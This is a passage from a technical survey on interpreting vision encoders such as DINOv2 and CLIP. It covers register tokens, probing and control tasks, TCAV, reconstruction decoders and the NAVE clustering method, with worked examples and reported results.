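The high-norm tokens held less information about their own patches and more about the whole image than other tokens did. In aircraft classification, a single high-norm token did almost as well as the class token, which reached 87.3% accuracy. Darcet and colleagues infer that large models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store and process global information. Reading one of these tokens as a description of its patch, for example blank sky, would therefore be misleading.

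They retrained the models with registers, the extra learned tokens that belong to no patch. The high-norm outliers then disappeared from the output of DINOv2 and the two other models they tested, and attention maps became smoother. One method for finding objects without labels improved its score on a standard collection from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2, but its score fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1, with OpenCLIP, an image-text model.

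Adding registers may not require retraining. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the outliers to a small set of neurons that add very large values to certain tokens. This finding makes it possible to add registers to a finished model and get performance comparable to a model trained with them. These "register neurons" also show that some individual neurons have an identifiable role.

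Fel and colleagues studied a DINOv2 model with registers and found that hundreds of the units in their dictionary were active only on the register tokens. The ones they examined responded to properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur and artistic style. This fits the idea that registers take over global information, but the patch tokens may still carry some of it too.

In the same model, several object classes depended on what Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere" units. The rabbit unit was active on tokens around the rabbit but not on the rabbit itself, and it stopped responding when they removed the rabbit from the image. The background tokens carried information about an animal outside their patches. A heatmap of this unit would highlight the background and wrongly suggest that the classifier relied on grass.

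Registers may also make the encoder's overall output harder to trace. According to *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025), the class token can take information from the registers instead of from the patches. The patch tokens, though cleaner, might then be less useful for tracing where the class token's summary of the image came from.

### Whether tokens keep objects apart

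A group of tokens might still describe an object even if one token does not describe its patch. Khajuria, Dias and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders*, using photographs with a main object, such as a cat or dog, and a secondary one, such as a chair or couch. They balanced the combinations so that one object gave no clue to the other. They averaged the tokens on each object and trained linear probes to identify both objects from each average.

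The tokens on one object usually identified that object well, but they also identified the other object in the image. In CLIP's transformer, tokens on the secondary object identified the main one in 88% of cases, where guessing between two options would give 50%. Tokens on the main object identified the secondary one in 60%, where guessing among four would give 25%. A convolutional version of CLIP scored 80% and 59% on the same two tests, so attention cannot explain all of the overlap. Some of it may come from patches at the edge of an object that include part of its neighbour.

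The class token could not replace an object's own tokens. In BLIP, an image-text model trained to write captions, the secondary object could be identified from the class token in 66% of cases and from its own tokens in 81%.

An encoder may also represent which patches belong together, a property known as object binding. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi et al., 2025) trained a probe to decide whether two patches come from the same object. The probe multiplies entries of one patch's token by entries of the other's, so it can detect relations that a weighted sum of the two tokens would miss. On DINOv2-Large it was right for 90.2% of pairs, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". Its best accuracy was 84.2% on a supervised transformer, 82.9% on CLIP, and 76.3% on a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden patches.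 Binding therefore seems to depend on the training objective as well as the architecture.

Comparing tokens directly also worked better than first assigning each token to an object and then comparing the assignments. Listing each token's properties separately could therefore leave out information about which tokens belong together. In a test image with several red cars, the probe increasingly separated the individual cars up to the middle layers, then began to group them together in later layers.

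The 90% figure may overstate how well the encoder groups patches from across a whole object, because two random patches from one object are usually close to each other. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) measured the effect of distance in DINOv3. For objects covering at least 64 patches, the probe gave an average probability of 0.74 that two patches belonged to the same object when they were at most three patches apart, and 0.50 when they were more than 22 apart. The decline also appeared in DINOv2 and CLIP and with three kinds of probe, but its size varied considerably with the probe. Singal acknowledges that some decline is expected, since neighbouring patches tend to have similar activations.

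The signal that remained at long distances seemed to reflect an object's class more than its identity. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, about twice the gap for plain cosine similarity. The study is a preprint that covers only a few layers, so the exact numbers may change. But a probe like this, used to find one chair in a row, would probably merge some neighbouring chairs, and it would probably split a large sofa into pieces.

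## Probing: testing for properties chosen in advance

A probe is a small model that predicts a chosen property from activations. It can combine all the entries of an activation, so it may work even when no single neuron represents the property. But someone has to choose the property and label images for it.

### Training a linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers, because they measure each layer of a network without changing it. For an activation a, a linear probe computes

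$$p = \text{softmax}(Wa + b)$$

W has one row of weights per class, b has one number per class, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training changes only W and b. It minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average negative log of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. The researcher then measures accuracy on held-out images, which were not used in training.

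With two classes, the probe needs only one weight vector w and one number b, and the probability is σ(w·a + b), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose the training set has a striped image with activation (2, 1) and a plain one with activation (−2, 1). If w and b start at zero, both images get a probability of 0.5 for "striped". A gradient step of size 1 adds each activation to w, multiplied by the label (1 or 0) minus the probability:

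$$w = 0.5 \times (2, 1) - 0.5 \times (-2, 1) = (2, 0)$$

The second entry cancels because it is the same for both images, and b stays at zero. The probe now classifies both training images correctly, but it makes a mistake on one of four held-out images:

| Held-out image | Activation | w·a | Probability of "striped" | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | (1, 3) | 2 | 0.88 | Yes |
| Striped | (3, −1) | 6 | 0.998 | Yes |
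| Plain | (−1, 2) | −2 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Plain | (1, −2) | 2 | 0.88 | No |

Alain and Bengio trained probes on ResNet-50 to predict the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The error was 94% after the first of the 16 blocks, 77% after the eighth and 31% after the last. They averaged each channel over the image, so the first probe had 256 inputs and the last had 2,048, which probably explains part of the improvement. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% within the third stage, where every probe had 1,024 inputs.

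### Present, decodable and used

Saying that an encoder "encodes stripes" can mean three things. Stripes are *present* in the activations if some function, however complicated, can recover them. They are *linearly decodable* if a weighted sum of the activation values can recover them. They are *used* if the model's output depends on them.

Showing that a representation contains some information doesn't show that the information is easy to use. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of raw data. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would let a person notice the lion in time to escape. No layer of a network can add information about the image that the pixels lacked, so deeper layers can only make the existing information easier to decode. Hewitt and Liang (2019) add in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation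 loses no information, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. Such a probe could be an entire vision model, so its success would be almost no evidence about the encoder.

A linear probe makes a more specific claim, but its failure does not show that a property is absent. Take an encoder that gives four objects these activations:

| Object | Activation | First entry | Product of the entries |
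|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Blue square | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 |
| Red circle | (−1, −1) | −1 | 1 |
| Blue circle | (−1, 1) | −1 | −1 |

The first entry gives the shape, so a linear probe for shape is always right. The product gives the colour, but no straight line separates red from blue. A linear probe for colour trained on equal numbers of the four objects ends with all its weights at zero and does no better than chance. A failed probe therefore shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point in the network, as *Excess Separability* (2026) notes. Another layer or more training images might give a different result.

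A successful probe does not show that the model uses the property. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this to the fact that researchers train the probe separately, without using the model's own output. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports experiments with a language network in which probes recovered a property of the input well above chance, even though it was random noise with respect to the network's task. Similarly, an X-ray encoder could record which hospital took the image even if the diagnosis depends entirely on something else.

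### Control tasks and other baselines

Even a high score on held-out data may reflect what the probe has learned more than what the encoder represents. Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, a language model, with probes that assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising which word has which tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

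| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have reached much of its score by memorising. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

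This test does not transfer to images in an obvious way. The control task works because the same words appear in the training text and the held-out text, whereas a photograph normally appears only once. If every photograph had its own random label, any probe would be at chance on new photographs, and the control would be uninformative. A researcher could instead give each dog breed a random label, but an encoder that separates breeds well would make those labels easy to learn, so the probe would look unselective. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a similar objection for language models, after a probing method that looked selective in other tests scored 74% on random tags.

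An untrained encoder is a simpler baseline for images. Boubekki and colleagues also compared their clusters with those from one. Alain and Bengio found that, on a collection of handwritten digits, the probe error fell from 8% to 2% within a network whose weights were still random.

### Testing a probe's direction against an output

One way to get from decodability towards use is to check whether the model's output responds to the direction that a probe has found. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, do this with a method called TCAV, for "testing with concept activation vectors". The user collects images of a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images. A linear classifier learns to separate their activations at one layer. The concept activation vector v is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards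 the concept and scaled to length 1. If hₖ(a) is the score that the rest of the network computes for class k from the activation a, the sensitivity of that score to the concept is

$$S = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(a + \epsilon v) - h_k(a)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(a) \cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the fraction of images of class k for which S is positive. In the striped example, v is (1, 0). Suppose the network computes its zebra score as a₁a₂, the product of the activation's two entries. The gradient is then (a₂, a₁), and S equals a₂. S is 3 for the activation (1, 3) and −1 for (3, −1), so if there were only two zebra photographs and they had these activations, the TCAV score would be 0.5.

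Even a random set of images produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of an image classifier, this test removed a misleading result in which the concept "dotted" seemed important for zebras.

They also tested TCAV in a case where they could estimate the right answer. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They estimated how much each network relied on the picture itself from its accuracy on photographs without captions. The TCAV scores closely followed this estimate. When 50 people looked at heatmaps from the networks instead, they correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more 52% of the time,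 compared with 50% for guessing.

In a model that graded diabetic eye disease, TCAV gave a high score to a type of aneurysm for the mild grade, although doctors associate it with the next grade up. The model often graded mild cases too high, and the score suggested a plausible cause.

TCAV needs an output to test, such as a class score, and a DINO encoder has no classes of its own. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of S, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every image scores 1. ResNet-50's class scores are linear in its final averaged vector, so each class score has the same gradient there for every image, and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. A direction may also represent something other than the concept it is named after. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a direction learned from photographs of CEOs, pinstripes came first, which suggests that the direction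 partly represented suits or ties.

### Probes and interventions on scatter plots

A more direct test of whether a model uses a property is to replace part of the encoder's activations and see what the model answers. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) combined this test with probes to find out why multimodal models misread simple charts. The team generated 768 scatter plots with 1 to 16 points, each point with its own combination of shape and colour. The models had to count the points, give a point's position, calculate the distance between two points, find the smallest or largest value, and find the mean position. InternVL3 answered 69.3% of the 3,968 questions correctly, LLaVA-OneVision 55.7% and LLaMA-3.2 55%. All three models' counting accuracy fell from 100% with one point to 0% with sixteen.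 Newer models do better, and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 95.4% across the tasks.

Tartaglini and colleagues tested whether the encoders had lost the positions by training 16 linear probes per layer, one for each kind of point, such as "red square". They trained the probes on 1,200 plots and tested them on 400 others, whose combinations of x and y had not occurred in training. The probes found every position correctly in the vision encoders of all three models. Accuracy was lower in the language models, and for LLaVA-OneVision it dropped sharply and did not recover.

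For the interventions, they ran a model on two plots with the same question and copied encoder tokens from one plot into the other. An intervention succeeded if the model's answer changed to the correct answer for the source plot. At the first layer, copying only the tokens that contained the data points succeeded every time. This is expected, because before any self-attention, copying those tokens is equivalent to replacing that part of the image. In deeper layers, copying them became less effective relative to copying the whole layer, and copying the whole layer also worked better than copying only the other tokens. The information that determines the answer therefore spreads across tokens as it moves through the encoder, which agrees with the evidence that a patch token need not describe its own patch.

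Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the main problem is in passing information from the encoder to the language model. Another of their experiments supports this. When they gave LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision the correct coordinates as text, the models' answers improved substantially on most tasks.

The probe results alone are weaker evidence. Each probe on LLaMA-3.2's encoder took all 1,601 tokens as input, or about two million numbers. The plots had a white background and only 64 possible positions, so a weighted sum of the raw pixels might also find the red square. The 100% accuracy shows that the encoder kept the positions, but not that it made them easier to decode. The probes on the language model used the tokens of the task prompt, and a model may not need to copy every coordinate into those tokens. The interventions show that the encoder's tokens affect the answer, but not that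 the language model uses the same directions as the probes to find positions.

### Only what someone has labelled

Probes and TCAV can find only properties that someone thought to label, and better controls cannot remove this limit. More labels help, but there are soon too many combinations to label. The 1,197 concepts in the Broden collection form 715,806 pairs, and most pairs would be too rare in any set of photographs to train a probe.

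### Reconstruction as a probe

A probe can output an image instead of a label. Allakhverdov and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct photographs from SigLIP and SigLIP 2 features, which does not require choosing a property in advance. The decoder has four transformer blocks followed by layers that enlarge the result to full size. They trained it on 115,000 photographs to minimise squared pixel error. Because the decoder is nonlinear, a good reconstruction shows that information is present, but not that it is linearly decodable or used.

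Allakhverdov and colleagues scored each reconstruction by the cosine similarity between its CLIP or SigLIP 2 vector and the original image's. Reconstructions from SigLIP 2's output scored higher than those from SigLIP's, and the difference was statistically significant. They then ranked a wider range of encoders and found that higher resolution and image-based training objectives gave better reconstructions. Their examples for resolution included SAM at 1,024 pixels, InternViT at 448 and SigLIP 2 at 512. I put little weight on the wider ranking as evidence about training objectives, because the encoders' outputs differ so much in size. SAM produces 4,096 × 768 numbers per image, about 21 times as many as a CLIP model with 196 tokens. Comparing SigLIP with SigLIP 2 is much fairer because their outputs are the same size.

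The decoder also makes it possible to see what a change to the activations does. Allakhverdov and colleagues swapped the red and blue channels of 1,024 photographs and looked for one matrix Q that turns each original token into the corresponding token of the swapped photograph. They required Q to preserve lengths and angles, and to restore the original when applied twice. In two dimensions, such a matrix could exchange the entries of (red, blue):

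$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix that swaps red and blue leaves their total, the direction (1, 1), unchanged and reverses their difference, the direction (1, −1). The matrix for SigLIP 2 similarly keeps some directions and reverses others. Applying it to the tokens of new photographs made the decoder produce almost the same images as it did from photographs whose red and blue values had been swapped. A single linear operation thus reproduces a change of colour across many scenes, although it does not identify a neuron or a named direction for "red".

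### What the decoder fills in

A reconstruction can contain details that the encoder lost, because the decoder has learned what photographs usually look like. If z is the encoder's output for an image x, the decoder with the lowest possible squared error produces

$$R(z) = \mathbb{E}[x \mid z]$$

which is the average of all the images that could have produced z. Suppose an encoder discards colour but still represents bananas. The decoder would paint them yellow, and the result would look correct for nearly every photograph. Where the possible images differ more, the average is blurred, which at least gives a sign that something is missing. A decoder trained to make realistic images could replace the blur with sharp, invented detail. The scores may not reveal this, because CLIP could rate a plausible dog as close to the original even if its markings were wrong.

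Images with unusual colours are a good test, because a decoder that filled in typical colours would get them wrong. In the colour-swap experiment, the decoder reproduced the unnatural colours of the swapped photographs, so it must have obtained much of the colour from the encoder.

In another experiment, Allakhverdov and colleagues learned a linear map from the tokens of grey photographs to those of their colour versions. When they applied it to the tokens of new grey photographs, the decoded images had plausible colours for skin, grass and sky. This result is harder to interpret because the decoder may have supplied some of the green in the grass, though the tokens for grey grass probably contain something specific to grass.

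The decoder can also fail to recover information that the activations contain. Comparing encoders with the same decoder design and training photographs reduces both problems, but one encoder's activations may still suit that design better.

### Predicting the encoder from the labels

Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, reverse the direction of prediction. They first divide the encoder's image vectors into 1,000 clusters with k-means, which groups vectors that lie close together. They then describe each image by a long list of labels for objects, scenes, materials and textures, many of them supplied by other trained classifiers. Finally, a linear model learns to predict an image's cluster c from its labels y. The result is a measure of mutual information:

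$$I(c; y) = H(c) - H(c \mid y)$$

H(c) is the uncertainty about the cluster before seeing the labels, and H(c | y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, estimated from the linear model's error on held-out images.

The four coloured shapes show the advantage of the reversal. If each forms a cluster of equal size, H(c) is 2 bits. Knowing the shape leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, and knowing the colour as well leaves none, so the labels explain the clusters completely. The linear model only has to give the "red square" cluster one point for "red" and one for "square". An ordinary linear probe for colour failed on the same activations. A probe for "red square" would have worked, but someone would have had to choose that combination in advance.

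Laina and colleagues found that the reverse-probing scores of self-supervised encoders broadly followed their accuracy with ordinary linear probes, though the two rankings differed in places. For example, the ResNet-50 version of DINO had a higher probe accuracy than OBoW, another self-supervised network (75.3% against 73.8%), but a lower reverse-probing score (68.7 against 71.5 out of 100). The scores depend on the number of clusters, so they are comparable only when that number is the same. They also don't reflect any differences within a cluster.

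Reverse probing still depends on labels, but it gives some idea of what they miss. If the labels predict the clusters poorly, the encoder may be grouping images by a property the labels don't cover, though the linear model may also be too simple or the clusters arbitrary. In one case, ImageNet's label "French horn" fitted two clusters equally well. Adding labels such as "person" and "human hand" made the linear model much better at telling the two clusters apart.

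## Clustering: grouping image regions the encoder treats as alike

Reverse probing uses labels only to describe clusters that an algorithm has already found in the activations. A person can instead look at the image regions in each cluster and judge what they have in common, so clustering can reveal a property that nobody thought to label. If an X-ray encoder responds to the text that one hospital prints in the corner of its images, those corners may form their own cluster. But a clustering algorithm always returns clusters, even for an untrained encoder, and a person still has to work out what they mean.

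### K-means

K-means divides activations into K clusters, and the user chooses K. It tries to minimise the total squared distance between each activation aᵢ and the centroid of its cluster, which is the mean of the activations in it:

$$\sum_i \lVert a_i - \mu_{z(i)} \rVert^2$$

Here z(i) is the cluster that contains activation i, and μ is that cluster's centroid. The algorithm starts with K centroids, often K of the activations themselves. It assigns every activation to the nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the mean of its activations, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. Neither step can increase the total, so the algorithm eventually stops, but it may stop at a poor solution.

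Suppose an encoder gives bright fur the activation (0, 0), dark fur (0, 2), bright grass (3, 0) and dark grass (3, 2). With K = 2, the result depends on the starting centroids:

| Starting centroids | Final clusters | Final centroids | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright fur, bright grass | Fur and grass | (0, 1) and (3, 1) | 4 |
| Bright fur, dark fur | Bright and dark | (1.5, 0) and (1.5, 2) | 9 |

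Someone who saw only the second result might conclude that the encoder mainly separates bright from dark, although the difference between fur and grass is larger. One common remedy is to run the algorithm several times and keep the result with the lowest total. Another is to favour starting centroids that are far apart, as the variant k-means++ does.

### Colouring patches by three principal components

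The red, green and blue pictures from the DINO work are another way of grouping patches. Principal component analysis (PCA), the method behind them, subtracts the mean activation ā and finds the direction along which the activations vary most:

$$v_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert v \rVert = 1} \sum_i \big(v \cdot (a_i - \bar{a})\big)^2$$

The second component is the direction perpendicular to v₁ with the most remaining variation, and so on. An activation's score on a component is the dot product of the centred activation with that component. Each patch's first three scores set its amounts of red, green and blue, so patches with similar activations get similar colours.

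Oquab and colleagues applied PCA twice to DINOv2's patch features. They found that the sign of a patch's score on the first component separated the main object from the background, so they kept only the patches with a positive score. They then ran a second PCA on the remaining patches of three images from the same category. When the new scores are shown as colours, the colours often match the same body part across images, although nobody trained DINOv2 to find parts.

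The colours are arbitrary. Reversing a component's sign or assigning it to another colour gives an equally valid picture, so each picture has 8 × 6 = 48 versions. Siméoni and colleagues tried them all and showed the one that looked most compelling. The choice does not change which patches are similar, but it can make a boundary easier or harder to see. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) reorders each model's components and flips their signs to match those of a reference model, which makes the models easier to compare.

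Three colours can show only three components, and later components usually account for little of the variation. *DINO-Tok* (2025) reports that a few components hold most of the variance in DINO features, with the rest spread thinly across many others. To display more than three, Boubekki and colleagues coloured each patch by the component on which it had the largest absolute score. Their maps barely changed beyond six components, whereas k-means kept dividing the scene into finer regions as K increased.

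The colouring rule explains part of this result. Four patches with scores (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1) would all get the same colour, because the first component has the largest score in magnitude for each, even though its sign differs between them. K-means with K = 4 would separate them. The later components may therefore carry information that the maps don't show. *vividRGB* (2026) combines the two methods by reducing each 768-number DINOv3 activation to 16 PCA scores and then running k-means on the scores with K = 6.

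### Clustering segments from a separate algorithm

In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) applied ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanations), an early method for explaining networks with clusters, to an image classifier. For each class, they took 50 images and cut each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, with SLIC, an algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. They resized the segments, passed each one through the classifier, and grouped the activations with k-means. They then used TCAV to estimate how much each cluster mattered to the class. For basketball, the most important cluster showed the players' jerseys, not the ball.

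People could easily recognise the clusters. Thirty participants looked at sets of six segments and picked the one that did not belong. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% of the time for hand-labelled examples.

However, SLIC does not use the encoder, so ACE's regions, like those of Explain Any Concept, may not match how the encoder divides the scene. In *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, Bianchi, Campi and colleagues add that the padding around each segment can introduce artefacts. ACE is also slow, since each image requires 145 passes through the network.

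*ECLAD* (Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe, 2022) avoided these problems by clustering the activations of whole images. It enlarged the feature maps of several layers to the size of the image, joined them into one vector per pixel, and ran k-means on these vectors. Each image passes through the network once, and the regions come from the network's own activations.

### NAVE step by step

Neuro-Activated Vision Explanations (NAVE), the method of Boubekki and colleagues, also clusters joined activations. It does not use a classifier, so it also works for DINO encoders. It has six steps:

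1. Choose one or more blocks of the encoder and record their activations.
2. Upsample the grids to a common size, preferably that of the first chosen block.
3. Normalise each block's vectors to length 1.
4. Scale them by dividing by 1 + c, where c is the block's number of channels.
5. Concatenate the vectors at each location into one composite pixel.
6. Cluster the composite pixels with k-means and give each cluster a colour.

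For ResNet-50, NAVE's "blocks" are the four stages of the network. With blocks 3 and 4, a composite pixel has 1,024 + 2,048 = 3,072 numbers. If ûⱼ and v̂ⱼ are the normalised vectors of two locations in block j, the squared distance that k-means uses is

$$d^2 = \sum_j \frac{\lVert \hat{u}_j - \hat{v}_j \rVert^2}{(1 + c_j)^2}$$

The same difference therefore counts for 1/1,025² in block 3 and 1/2,049² in block 4, so the deeper block has about a quarter of the shallower block's weight, or a fifth of the total. These unequal weights are probably correct, although Boubekki and colleagues state that the two blocks have the same number of channels in the dilated ResNet-50 they used, which would make the weights equal. Dilation normally keeps the later grids larger without changing the number of channels.

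NAVE can cluster a single image to show how the encoder divides that scene, or cluster many images together so that a user can follow one cluster from image to image. In one example, Boubekki and colleagues used a small ResNet and hierarchical clustering to group the locations in 800 bird photographs into ten clusters. One cluster mostly covered backgrounds and another covered feather patterns. A third covered heads, eyes, tails and long feathers, but also watermarks. They interpret this third cluster as features that the network associates with birds. It could also be partly a leftover group, because the algorithm has to assign every location to a cluster. On the four birds they show, the clusters were more consistent than the regions found by CRAFT, a dictionary-learning method.

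### Classification from cluster sizes

To test whether the clusters retain information about an image's class, Boubekki and colleagues described each image by the proportion of its area in each cluster. They trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to predict the class from these proportions. With blocks 3 and 4 of ResNet-50, the random forest classified 89.5% of images correctly on STL-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, compared with 87.6% for the network itself. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the random forest reached 99.1% and the network 99.4%.

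The STL-10 result is notable because the proportions don't record where anything is in the image. But the random forest is a probe trained on labels. Its accuracy shows that the clusters retain class information, though a person looking at the same proportions might not be able to name the class. MNIST is a weak test of what training adds, since Alain and Bengio's probes got only 2% of handwritten digits wrong on a network with random weights.

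### Localisation when the answer selects the segment

The localisation test measures whether clusters match objects. VOC07 is a collection of everyday photographs in which people have drawn a box around each object. Boubekki and colleagues divided each photograph into five clusters and drew a box around each segment. They used the hand-drawn boxes to select the segment that fitted best. An image counted as a success if the intersection over union of that segment's box and the hand-drawn box (their shared area divided by their combined area) was above 50%.

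With a DINO encoder, NAVE succeeded on 62.7% of the images. LOST and TokenCut, two methods for finding objects without labels, reached 61.9% and 68.8%, and Boubekki and colleagues describe NAVE as on par with the state of the art. The comparison favours NAVE, because its best segment is selected using the correct answer, while LOST and TokenCut have to choose a box without it. If each of five segments had an independent 10% chance of fitting an object, picking one at random would succeed on 10% of images, and always picking the best would succeed on 41%. NAVE's score is therefore an upper bound on how often it would find the object if it had to choose a segment itself.

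The score also depends on how the boxes are drawn. The main results use an inner box, which is centred on the segment's median position and extends in each direction only as far as the nearer edge. An outer box encloses the whole segment. The following table gives the percentage of successes on VOC07 for the small vision transformer (ViT-S) and the Base one (ViT-B):

| Encoder | 3 clusters, inner box | 5 clusters, inner box | 7 clusters, inner box | 5 clusters, outer box |
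|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, untrained | 52.6 | 45.2 | 41.7 | 52.9 |
| ViT-S, supervised on ImageNet | 62.0 | 68.7 | 66.0 | 74.9 |
| ViT-S, DINO | 58.6 | 63.1 | 58.5 | 74.3 |
| ViT-B, supervised on ImageNet | 49.6 | 44.1 | 39.8 | 52.8 |
| ViT-B, DINOv2 | 62.8 | 63.8 | 59.0 | 71.3 |

With five clusters, the supervised ViT-S scored 68.7%, 23.5 points more than the untrained one. This gap is the best evidence that NAVE reflects what an encoder has learned, and it is closer to the encoder's contribution than the full score is. With three clusters, the gap shrinks to 9.4 points. SLIC, which uses no encoder, scored 43.1%, almost as much as the untrained transformer. An untrained transformer probably still passes on some of each patch's colour, and colour alone is often enough to outline a large object.

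Training does not always raise the score. A ViT-S trained on STL-10 reached 44.2% and one trained on chest X-rays 42.8%, so neither did better than random weights. Boubekki and colleagues attribute this to the small size of STL-10 and to the difference between X-rays and everyday photographs.

They also conclude that supervised training gives better localisation than DINO. The difference is about six points with inner boxes but only 0.6 with outer boxes. Inner boxes give lower scores to segments with uneven shapes, so most of the difference may come from the shapes of DINO's segments and not from how well they find objects.

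### The low score of the larger transformer

The supervised ViT-B scored 44.1%, slightly less than the untrained ViT-S. Boubekki and colleagues suggest that the model is too large for its task, so it either learned spurious features or divided objects into smaller parts that NAVE failed to put back together. The first would be a fault in the encoder and the second a fault in NAVE.

Size alone cannot be the cause, because the ViT-B trained with DINOv2 scored 63.8%. Using more clusters does not help either, as the supervised ViT-B's score falls from 49.6% with three clusters to 39.8% with seven. The untrained ViT-S shows the same decline, so the decline need not mean that the supervised ViT-B divides objects into parts. Alternatively, the supervised ViT-B may represent objects along directions in which its features vary little. These directions would have little effect on k-means, because large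 differences dominate the squared distance.

The localisation experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. A linear probe trained to label each object's patches would help. If it did well on the supervised ViT-B, the information would be present and NAVE would have missed it. If it did badly, the encoder would be the more likely cause, although the information could still be there in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. This uncertainty is a serious problem for someone inspecting an unfamiliar encoder, because a poor map could mean a poor encoder or a poor fit between the encoder and k-means.

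### Segmentation and the best possible labels

To test segmentation, Boubekki and colleagues used COCO photographs in which every pixel belongs to one of 27 broad categories, such as "animal" or "furniture". The clusters have no names, so the test must match them to categories. One version assigns each cluster in an image the category that gives the highest score.

With this advantage, NAVE labelled almost 100% of pixels correctly when it included the first block of the ResNet. Its mean intersection over union, which averages the overlap across categories, was above 80%. Boubekki and colleagues attribute these scores largely to smaller segments. If every pixel were its own segment, choosing the best label for each would give a perfect score with any encoder, or even without one. Like the localisation result, these scores are upper bounds.

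Using only the last block reduces this problem. NAVE then still did better than PiCIE, a method designed to segment images without labels, and did at least as well when PiCIE's labels were also chosen to maximise the score. Adding shallower blocks made NAVE's results worse when its labels were not chosen to maximise the score, so the same change can raise or lower the score depending on how the labels are chosen.

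### Whether several depths help

NAVE is designed to combine several depths of the encoder, but the results give limited support for this. With the default settings, adding block 2 of ResNet-50 to blocks 3 and 4 lowers the classification score on STL-10 from 89.5% to 86.2% and the localisation score on VOC07 from 63.5% to 60.5%. For vision transformers, Boubekki and colleagues settle on the last block alone.

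The scaling step may cause part of the decline. Normalising already makes the blocks comparable, because two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, however many entries they have. Dividing by the number of channels as well gives shallow blocks more weight. When block 2, which has 512 channels, is included, it gets about 76% of the total weight, compared with 19% for block 3 and 5% for block 4, so the deepest block has very little influence on the clusters.

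Boubekki and colleagues repeated both tests without one or both steps:

| Steps used | STL-10, blocks 3–4 | STL-10, blocks 2–4 | VOC07, blocks 3–4 | VOC07, blocks 2–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalise and scale | 89.5 | 86.2 | 63.5 | 60.5 |
| Normalise only | 90.0 | 90.2 | 63.4 | 59.3 |
| Scale only | 88.0 | 88.7 | 63.5 | 59.7 |
| Neither | 88.3 | 88.2 | 63.5 | 59.7 |

Without scaling, adding block 2 no longer harms classification, and normalising alone gives the highest STL-10 scores. Localisation gets worse in all four cases, by three to four points. Shallow layers mostly respond to colours and textures, so adding them may split an object into regions that don't fit its box. None of these comparisons tests whether block 3 adds anything useful to block 4.

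### A watermark in chest X-rays

NAVE's most interesting use is finding faults. Boubekki and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks to detect pneumonia on X-rays from a single hospital. For some of the networks, they put a small black box at a random position in every training image without pneumonia, so a network could recognise those images from the box alone. They also trained with and without augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, for example in colour or orientation. They then fitted ten clusters to the last two blocks' activations for 200 images.

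| Training images | Augmentation | What the NAVE maps show |
|---|---|---|
| No black boxes | Yes | Detailed regions, with the upper and lower lungs separate |
| No black boxes | No | Simpler regions |
| Black boxes | Yes | Organs still visible, with less effect from the box |
| Black boxes | No | The box and part of the abdomen, but almost no other organs |

For the network trained with black boxes and no augmentation, the region around the box was much larger than the box itself. An attribution map might have revealed the box too, since the network's prediction probably relied on it. But NAVE also suggests that the encoder no longer separated the lungs from their surroundings, which would matter to anyone reusing the encoder for another task.

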